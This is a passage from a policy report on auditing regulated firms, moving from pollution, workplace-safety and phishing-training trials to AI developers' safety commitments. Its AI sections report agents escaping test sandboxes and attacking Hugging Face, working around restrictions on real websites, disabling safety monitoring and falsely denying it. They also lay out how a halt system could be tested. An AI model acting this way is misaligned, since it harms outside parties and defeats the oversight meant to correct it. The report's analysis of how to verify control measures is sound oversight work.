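The trial did not isolate the effect of random assignment or central payment. The case for combining them with back-checks rests mostly on economic reasoning. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and still invent the readings. If the plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some back-checks. Both arguments are plausible, but a regulator who adopted only central payment couldn't cite the 80 percent figure as evidence for that policy.

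### Extra inspections of ordinary plants

The same four researchers ran a second trial in Gujarat alongside the first, with the pollution board's own inspectors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

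According to the researchers, the extra inspectors went to the wrong plants. They visited plants at random, so if 5 percent of plants were extreme polluters, only about 5 percent of visits would reach one. The board was much better at finding extreme violators when it chose which plants to inspect. It inspected half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The board saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a visit to an ordinary plant gave the manager little reason to change anything.

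Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The estimate comes from a simulation based on the trial, so it depends on their model of how the board and the plants behave. They also found that the board had poor information about pollution, so better measurements would help it choose which plants to inspect.

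Randomness helped in one Gujarat trial and seems to have hurt in the other, but the results don't conflict because the trials randomized different things. The first assigned auditors to plants at random, which stopped plants from picking a friendly auditor. The second randomly selected which plants to check, so inspectors spent much of their time at plants where there was little wrongdoing to find.

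### Workplace inspections in California

Random inspections worked better in California. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections at random from lists of eligible workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. It tracked injuries from four years before the inspection to four years after, according to Safety News Alert's *Random inspections improve workplace safety*.

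Injury rates fell 9.4 percent relative to the uninspected workplaces, and injury costs fell 26 percent. The researchers detected no job losses, and Levine told Congress that they also found no reduction in sales or credit ratings.

The cost of injuries fell much more than their number, which suggests a real improvement in safety rather than underreporting by inspected employers. Employers who hid injuries would presumably start with minor ones, which are easiest to hide, and the number would then fall more than the cost.

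The results in Gujarat and California may differ because the trials compared different things. In Gujarat, the board was already inspecting plants in both groups, and the trial added visits. In California, many of the comparison workplaces may have gone years without an inspection, and a first visit probably teaches an employer more than an additional one. Penalties could also matter if California's inspectors made employers fix ordinary hazards, since Gujarat's board rarely took severe action against ordinary violators. Neither trial tested these explanations.

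A regulator can combine targeting with randomness by listing the riskiest companies first and then choosing among them at random. This keeps most of the benefit of targeting and still leaves a fair comparison group. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later federal trial of a program aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average US injury rate.

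### Phishing training at a hospital system

A better auditor can find out whether a company trains its staff as its policy requires, but not whether the training protects anyone. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested whether training protected 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health from phishing over eight months of 2023. Phishing messages try to trick people into revealing a password or installing malicious software.

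Each month the hospital system sent every employee in the study a fake phishing email. Employees who clicked the link saw a web page that depended on their randomly assigned group. Four groups saw training, either a page to read or an interactive exercise, with advice that was either general or specific to the email. The control group saw an error message.

On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The difference is statistically significant but too small to be of much use. In a company of 10,000 people, it would mean 170 fewer clicks per email, and an attacker may need only one click. By the end of the trial, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

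The wording of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. About 31 percent of recipients clicked on a message about vacation policy, and fewer than 2 percent clicked on one about an Outlook password. A company without a control group that sent the first email before training and the second after it could wrongly credit the training with a 94 percent drop in clicks.

Part of the problem is that the training reached few people. Only employees who clicked saw it, typically about a tenth of staff in a given month. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed only 24 percent of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive session were 19 percent less likely to click later, but they chose to finish it and may already have been more careful.

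Ho and colleagues also looked at the yearly security course, which about 84 percent of employees had completed on time. Employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long ago. This part of the study was not randomized, and it had no group that had never been assigned the course, so it could not detect a small permanent effect. But earlier studies suggest that the benefits of such courses fade within months.

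This is a means-ends gap. The US health department recommends yearly training and monthly phishing exercises for medium and large healthcare organizations. An auditor could confirm that UC San Diego Health did both and find little to criticize, even though employees kept clicking on phishing links.

Other trials had similar results. Lain and colleagues, in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found that this kind of training was ineffective and could have harmful side effects. Their smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit, but Ho and colleagues note that emails warning of consequences worked just as well. The 2021 study found that employees were more useful for reporting suspicious emails, which helped the company detect attacks. A phishing program might therefore be worth keeping for the reports, even if the training achieves little.

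### Applying the results to software companies

The phishing result applies most directly to software companies, because they use the same email and often buy the same training as hospitals. Their employees may be harder to fool than hospital staff, but are unlikely to spend much longer on a training page. A large company could also run this kind of trial itself, since it can easily randomize emails and count the clicks automatically.

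The audit and inspection trials are harder to repeat in security, because serious breaches are much rarer than pollution and injuries. Suppose that 2.4 percent of companies have a known breach each year, as hospitals did in Angst and colleagues' data. A one-year trial would need about 69,000 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9.4 percent reduction, the size of the California effect on injuries. Even if audits halved the breach rate, the trial would need about 1,900 companies per group. Only a few companies develop the largest AI models, far too few for a trial that uses disasters as its outcome.

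Researchers could instead measure controls, such as how many days a company takes to install critical patches, and compare auditors' findings with back-checks. Such a trial could show whether auditors became more honest and companies patched faster, but not whether faster patching prevented breaches. Similarly, an audit of UC San Diego Health's training records would not have shown how often employees clicked on phishing links.

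Digital evidence makes back-checks easier in some ways, because a second reviewer can repeat a scan or pull a fresh sample of logs without visiting a factory. But software auditors often rely on screenshots and exported records that the company prepared, whereas back-checkers in Gujarat took new samples from the pipe. Rechecking the same files would catch an auditor's misreading but not fabricated evidence, which DeepDelver accused Delve of producing for its customers. Back-checkers therefore need direct access to the system, and sometimes a different method. At Equifax, repeating the security team's scan with the same settings would have missed the vulnerable server again.

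A software company may also know much more about its systems than any inspector. In Gujarat the auditors had a fixed list of pollutants and knew where to measure them. An auditor assigned at random to a software company might spend weeks learning how its systems fit together, and the company could leave out the weakest ones when describing them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a client's business is expensive. But longer assignments also make auditors more familiar with the client, and in the study by Short and colleagues, factory auditors who had visited before reported slightly fewer violations.

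Targeting is harder for the same reason. Gujarat's board did well when it chose which plants to inspect because it had some idea which ones were dirty. A security regulator may have only a company's self-reported score or a tip from an employee. If those are poor guides, the regulator gives up less than Gujarat's board would by inspecting at random, and random inspections would also show which warning signs are reliable.

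The biggest obstacle may be weak penalties. Gujarat's plants responded to honest audits, but the board regulating them could cut off their electricity and often did. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense, and SB 53's penalties are small for the companies that face them. Independent auditors would probably still report more accurately under such rules, but companies would have less reason to fix what the auditors found.

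## AI developers' safety commitments and their conduct

Evidence on whether AI developers keep their safety commitments comes from researchers who scored what the companies published, incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026, and lawsuits. The scores cover the most companies but measure documents more than conduct. The companies' own reports are better evidence of conduct because a company has little reason to invent a failure, although it chooses which failures to report. The lawsuits contain the most serious claims, but no court has ruled on them.

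### Scoring what companies publish

Leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, including commitments to test models before release and to protect unreleased model weights. These are separate from the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

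Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't describe its defenses, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, would get the same zero as a company with no defenses. Companies could also get credit for describing a safeguard that their staff ignored. The zeros are worrying because they mean outsiders can't tell whether most of these companies protect their weights, but they don't prove neglect.

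*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It supported each score with reasoning and quotations from the framework. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best commitment on every criterion |
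|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods and AI developers have not. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, but it is a weaker excuse given the last column of the table, which shows that a company could score three times the median by copying promises its competitors have already made. It would gain most in governance, where it could also adopt practices from other industries without waiting for new science.

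Some of the lowest governance scores were for internal checks. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a job in detail. A zero means that a company's framework contains no such commitment. A company may employ auditors without mentioning them, or promise audits that it never holds. The study also checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was.

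Even a reviewer with full access to the companies would have trouble judging compliance because of how the frameworks are worded. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, such as whether to pause development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so if every company lowered its standards together, none would have broken its commitments. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often can't determine whether a company has kept its commitments. California will have the same difficulty enforcing SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks.

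In their December 2025 ratings, Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and that companies typically described research directions instead of measures. This weakness became notorious seven months later, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test. A careful reader can evidently learn from a framework which safeguards are missing, but not whether staff use the ones it lists.

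OpenAI and Anthropic, which came first in these two studies, are also the companies whose failures the public knows most about. The scores still have some value. Both studies reward companies for putting their commitments in writing, and a company that publishes more about its safeguards may also publish more about its failures. Angst and colleagues had a similar difficulty with hospitals, where more security technology was associated with more *reported* breaches.

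### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

An AI agent is a system that uses a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. To measure how well a model could attack computer systems, developers give agents built on it hacking problems in a sandbox, a test environment meant to keep them away from real targets. Developers often remove safeguards that a released model would have, because they can't measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. Protecting people outside the test then depends on the sandbox's isolation and on the people and software monitoring it.

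OpenAI failed to keep its agents off the internet in July 2026, and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the failure on August 26. The company said that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised both Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

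Other incidents emerged over the next few months. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Australia's public health insurance system. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

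| Incident | Relevant safeguard | Detection and notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | Isolated test environment and monitoring | Hugging Face alerted OpenAI days later |
| An OpenAI agent breaches the Australian portal, June | Isolation and monitoring of agents | The Australian government learned of it in September |
| Claude sends a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, July | Not described | About two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported it |
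| OpenAI's agents weaken the company's safety monitoring, disclosed in October | The monitoring itself | Not described |

The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, long enough for OpenAI's monitoring to raise an alarm while it was happening, but OpenAI learned about it from the victim. Equifax found its intruders itself, though it took 11 weeks. OpenAI went public fairly quickly once it knew about the attack. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) links to a July 22 story about the company's admission that its technology had acted on its own.

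Notifying the Australian government took much longer, and its prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable," although he considered its direct effects minor. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia's police used almost the same word for Anthropic's delay. The police website had marked the false tip as spam, so it probably wasted little of anyone's time, but Anthropic's own controls had let the tip through.

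OpenAI's October disclosure is in some ways more troubling than the attack. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents in two cases treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Agents that can weaken monitoring are a serious problem for a developer that relies on it to compensate for a weak sandbox.

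The delays did not necessarily violate SB 53, because its 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Most of these incidents also don't seem to meet the law's definition, since a breached data portal or a false tip to the police doesn't count unless, for example, somebody is hurt. The agent that denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring comes closest to meeting it, but deception of this kind counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

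Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. Most came before the attack on Hugging Face. Either OpenAI noticed them at the time and kept quiet, or its monitoring missed them and the company found them only when it went back and looked.

Outsiders have also found some incidents. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, cites press reports that an agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and that Claude got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. It also cites reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such incidents. The increase could mean that agents were misbehaving more often, or only that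 companies had started to look.

### What the companies changed

In its August report, OpenAI said it was setting up more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring, but in September a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The August changes may have been unfinished, or they may not have covered the route this model used. Either way, a second failure followed a clear warning, as in the FTC's data-security complaints.

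OpenAI's later changes are more specific. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a written, evidence-based safety argument, and a review both before a model moves from research to staff use and before release. According to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing controls* (2026), an automated news report from J News Network, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had also commissioned and published an independent report, notified affected organizations and created a framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behavior.

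Anthropic described the impact of its incidents as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Some of these changes are controls that can be tested, like a 48-hour patching rule. An assessor could order a halt at a random moment and time the response, or try to reach the internet from a training job. A phrase like "strengthened safeguards" is too vague to test this way. So far, the public has only the companies' word that the specific controls work, and OpenAI uses its own models to continually test its containment.

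Cutting off the internet makes a test safer, but it could also lead developers to underestimate what a model can do, because agents may behave differently when they can search the web or contact other computers. A developer might then rate the model below the level at which its framework requires more protection, and release it with too few safeguards. Developers could reduce this problem with a realistic imitation of the internet, though a capable model may be able to tell that it isn't real.

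### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation that a developer had broken its own framework under SB 53 came in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect, and concerned OpenAI's newly released coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the arguments on both sides.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier safety framework. When a model reaches that category, the framework calls for safeguards against it deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

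OpenAI replied that it didn't need the extra safeguards because, by its reading, they apply only if a model has high cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The company granted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

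OpenAI's defense works only if the company is right about both the wording and the model. The Midas Project challenged both. It argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release, and that the company couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy when an older, less advanced one already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find the wording ambiguous.

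OpenAI's position on long-range autonomy is awkward because the company says it has no definitive way to measure it and relies on proxies until it develops better tests. The Midas Project hasn't proved its case either, since a benchmark lead doesn't prove that a model can work alone for long periods. But the framework leaves the decision to OpenAI, and the uncertainty favored release. A more cautious company could have applied the safeguards because it couldn't measure autonomy well.

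The ambiguity should worry regulators more than the model itself. In LabMD, the court threw out an FTC order because a company can't be punished for disobeying a vague command. OpenAI wrote the vague wording itself, then interpreted it when a stricter reading would have delayed a product. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but nobody knows whether they would do the same with a safety framework. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect what OpenAI said about its compliance, but it doesn't obviously excuse a failure to comply.

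OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The public record contains an accusation, a denial and an admission that the wording was unclear, but no finding on whether OpenAI violated the law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires companies only to choose a plan, follow it and be honest about it.

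### California's complaint against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. His office announced that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court.

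The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI relies on a theory that would be familiar to FTC lawyers. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring of models and sandboxes strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. The state alleges that these statements misled customers and the public, because OpenAI knew that its models could be destructive and deceptive and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

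The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, lists the continuous, robust monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework among the commitments the state says OpenAI broke. If the state can prove this, it will have shown that OpenAI's daily work did not follow its published framework. OpenAI's records should settle much of this, since they would show whether a monitoring system was running in July and who received its alerts.

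| Allegation | OpenAI's position so far |
|---|---|
| Its agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face | Acknowledged in its August report |
| It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it | OpenAI's own account, according to the state |
| It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI told the attorney general's office this, according to the state |
| It missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped | No public admission |
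| It broke its internal policies and misled the public | No public admission |
| It obstructed the investigation | Says it has engaged constructively |

The court has not ruled on any of these allegations. The state makes them "based on information and belief," meaning that it believes them but hasn't necessarily confirmed them firsthand. J News Network reported when the suit was filed that OpenAI had not yet responded in court.

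The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different failures. If employees carried on after seeing that agents had escaped, they accepted a risk to other people, and the company's assurances look dishonest. If the monitoring missed the escapes, OpenAI may have believed what it told the public, much as Equifax's security team believed its clean scan. That would still be a serious failure in a company that had promised to watch closely, but the remedy would be better monitoring more than a change of attitude. Bonta attributes the attack to a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. That may be true, but an attack like this is also to be expected when sincere people rely on an inadequate sandbox.

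#### More than 80 incidents

The number of incidents is probably the most damaging fact in the complaint. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

OpenAI may have had reasons for the difference. Losing control of an agent could mean anything from an attack on another company to an agent that slipped past a restriction and did nothing else. If the 27 published cases were the ones that affected outsiders, most people would find the selection reasonable. Readers of the complaint can't tell whether they were, because the state says OpenAI refused to provide details about the full set. According to the state, the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

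The figure of 80 also doesn't measure how often OpenAI's agents escape, because the number of tests isn't public. Eighty failures in a thousand tests would suggest a far less reliable sandbox than 80 in ten million. Even a very low rate may be too high, because one failure can lead to about 700 agents attacking another company. The true number of failures could also be higher than 80, since OpenAI can count only the incidents it knows about.

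#### The legal claims and SB 53

The complaint's caption lists California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. A public nuisance interferes with a right shared by a community or a large number of people. The state argues that unsafe experiments endanger anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. It seeks orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties.

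The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. Headwaters Wire reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face, and counting each of those would bring the total to about $88 million. If the court counted each Californian whom OpenAI misled, a million people would bring it to $5 billion. Court orders could matter more than the penalties because they could dictate how OpenAI tests its models.

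The suit's caption does not mention SB 53, although the alleged failure to follow the Preparedness Framework sounds like exactly what that law prohibits. The state has also asked for penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, not the much larger ones under SB 53. *California v. OpenAI*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Digital Compliance Bureau, says the suit does not rest on an AI statute. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws.

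The state has plausible reasons to prefer the older Unfair Competition Law. To prove a violation of SB 53, it might have to argue about what the framework's wording required, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests how OpenAI would reply. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can compare what OpenAI told the public with what happened. SB 53 also concerns catastrophic risks, and access to five datasets falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The disadvantage is that California courts may learn nothing from this case about how to enforce a developer's framework.

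#### OpenAI's reply

Barmann quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI developers have recognized. Pusateri said the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards.

Pusateri has a point about the industry, since Anthropic reported similar behavior by Claude. If other developers' agents escape as often and their companies say less, the lawsuit could punish OpenAI for being relatively open. Companies watching the case may decide to record fewer incidents, which would make everyone less safe. But the defense doesn't answer the main allegation. Because every developer knows about the problem, each has more reason to be careful about promising the public constant oversight. The steps OpenAI says it has taken since July can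 show that it responded well, but not that its earlier assurances were true.

### The FTC's inquiries and the nonprofits' lawsuit

The FTC is also investigating. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models.

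A subpoena is a request for evidence, and the FTC drops most of its data-breach investigations without bringing a case. But the agency is using the same power over deceptive and unfair practices that it used against Wyndham and Uber, so it could charge an AI developer without a new law. Although it usually couldn't fine a company for a first offense, it could negotiate a consent order, as it has in data security cases.

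The November 12 lawsuit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs names Google, Meta and SpaceX along with Anthropic and OpenAI. It relies on the same Unfair Competition Law as California's suit but goes much further, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits argue that no reliable method exists to control these systems, and they quote the companies' leaders on the dangers. If they are right, a developer could follow its framework perfectly and still fail to protect the public. More honest companies and stricter auditors could not close such a means-ends gap without better safety methods.

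## Ways to check whether an AI developer keeps its commitments

A court may decide whether OpenAI did what it promised, but lawsuits are slow, and California sued only after the agents had attacked another company. A regulator, customer or board member who wants an earlier answer could use seven kinds of evidence, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it can reveal | How a paper program could still pass | Access it needs |
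|---|---|---|---|
| Officer certification | Who answers for the program | The officer signs without checking | None |
| Public reporting | What the company admits, and how its account changes | The company leaves out a failure, or never noticed it | None |
| Document review | Missing rules and weak reasoning | Staff ignore good documents | Internal policies, risk reports and decision records |
| Staff interviews | Rules that nobody follows | Staff keep quiet, or don't know | Private conversations with employees |
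| Sampling of records | How often staff followed a rule | The company invents records or leaves systems off the list | Complete logs and work tickets |
| Direct tests of controls | Whether a safeguard works when somebody tries it | Staff know when to expect the test | Permission to interfere with live systems |
| Continuous monitoring of logs | Failures between reviews | Some systems keep no logs, or nobody reads the alerts | Lasting access to live logs |

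The order is only approximate, because an engineer may mention something in an interview that no log records.

### Statements and documents

An officer who certifies compliance takes some personal risk if the statement is false. But the certificate doesn't show whether the officer checked thoroughly or took a colleague's word for it, so it may be more useful to a prosecutor later than to an outsider trying to judge compliance now.

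Public reports give outsiders more evidence, and some are candid. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure, in its August risk report, that for 11 months it had not applied its automated filters against biological weapons to exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. A developer that cared only about looking safe probably would not have volunteered this. Still, outsiders had to wait for Anthropic to find the problem and decide to publish it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, but a review by the company's own model cannot replace one by an outsider.

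A reviewer with internal documents can check whether a rule exists and whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. The main limitation is that documents describe what a company intended, which may differ from how it operates, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out in its report on third-party assessment.

Document review is also difficult when the company hasn't committed to a standard. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risk, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star." A reviewer could check the dates to see whether a document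 existed before training continued, but it would be much harder to fail the company because the document fell short of a full safety case.

### Interviews and records

At Equifax, an interview with the dispute portal's lead developer could have revealed the vulnerable server the scan missed. But interviews may also produce impressions that nobody has checked, such as one Equifax director's belief that staff usually patched on time after urgent alerts.

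Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or have money at stake as shareholders. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and having managers explain clearly what staff should tell a reviewer. It also notes that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management.

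Sampling records can reveal lapses that staff have forgotten or are afraid to report. Anthropic's missing filters affected 133 million exchanges. If these made up 1 percent of all the exchanges that should have been filtered, a reviewer who checked 300 of them at random would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one where the filter had not run. A sample of only customers' conversations would have missed the problem, however large the sample, because the affected exchanges were contractors'. Likewise, a sample drawn from the servers Equifax had mapped would have missed the unmapped ones.

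Reviewers can do many checks without seeing the trade secrets and personal data in a developer's records, which developers can reasonably object to sharing. For example, a reviewer can check the log entry to find out whether a filter ran, without reading the conversation. Where reviewers do need sensitive material, Homewood and colleagues suggest that they read it on the company's premises while the company records which files they open.

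### Testing OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene." The specific time limit makes this an unusually good commitment to test.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how Control Room stops a job. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a job that needs to stop, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job asks for model output, the servers check its permission and refuse. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the servers keep a temporary copy of permissions. If Control Room itself breaks or someone tampers with it, the servers are supposed to refuse every request until it works again. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs but not its public products, which have separate shutdown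 procedures.

An outside reviewer could test the claim as follows:

1. The population is every frontier research job that runs during a chosen three months. OpenAI supplies the list, and the reviewer compares it with the servers' own records to look for missing jobs.
2. The reviewer draws 59 random moments in those months and picks one running job at random each time. This favors long jobs, which seems reasonable because they have more time to do harm.
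3. An employee who has agreed to keep the test secret sends the halt order through the normal channel. The team running the job gets no warning.
4. The reviewer uses the servers' logs to find the time between the order and the job's last output.
5. A trial fails if any output appears after 35 seconds or if the log is missing. OpenAI passes only if all 59 trials succeed.

The test needs 59 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5 percent or more at 95 percent confidence. If each halt has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that fails 5 percent of the time would have about a 4.8 percent chance of passing all 59 trials (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048), and one that fails more often would have a lower chance. With 58 trials the chance would be 5.1 percent, slightly above the 5 percent limit for 95 percent confidence.

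| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

Ruling out a 5 percent failure rate is only modest assurance. If each of the roughly 80 incidents in California's complaint had required halting an agent, and 5 percent of halts had failed, about four agents would have kept running. A regulator might reasonably require 299 trials without a failure. A halt procedure that fails 1 percent of the time would have a 0.99^299 chance of passing, or just under 5 percent.

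The small test can also fail a good system. A system that fails only 1 percent of the time has a 45 percent chance of failing at least one of 59 trials. The reviewer could allow one failure, but would then need 93 trials to rule out a 5 percent failure rate. The reviewer would have to choose this rule in advance, because a company that can add trials after a failure will find it much easier to pass.

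#### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that all trials are equally likely to fail and are independent of each other. Fifty-nine halts in one data center on one afternoon would not be independent, because a single fault could affect them all. The test also depends on a complete job list, accurate clocks and staff who don't treat the chosen jobs specially. Its result applies only to the three months of the trials, because a software update the following week could change the failure rate.

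Random trials would mostly interrupt ordinary jobs, but a halt might be least reliable against an agent that weakens Control Room, as agents have already done to OpenAI's monitoring. Reviewers would therefore also need to attack the system deliberately. The formula would not apply to those attacks because they would not be a random sample.

A halt can also come too late because nobody orders it in time. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected stop. OpenAI's 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene, but the attack on Hugging Face had gone on for days before OpenAI learned of it. A reviewer could measure this longer delay by running a job that harmlessly imitates forbidden behavior and timing it from the first forbidden action to the last output. Programs the model has already started may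 keep running after its output is halted, so the reviewer should check for those too.

#### Commitments that nobody can test

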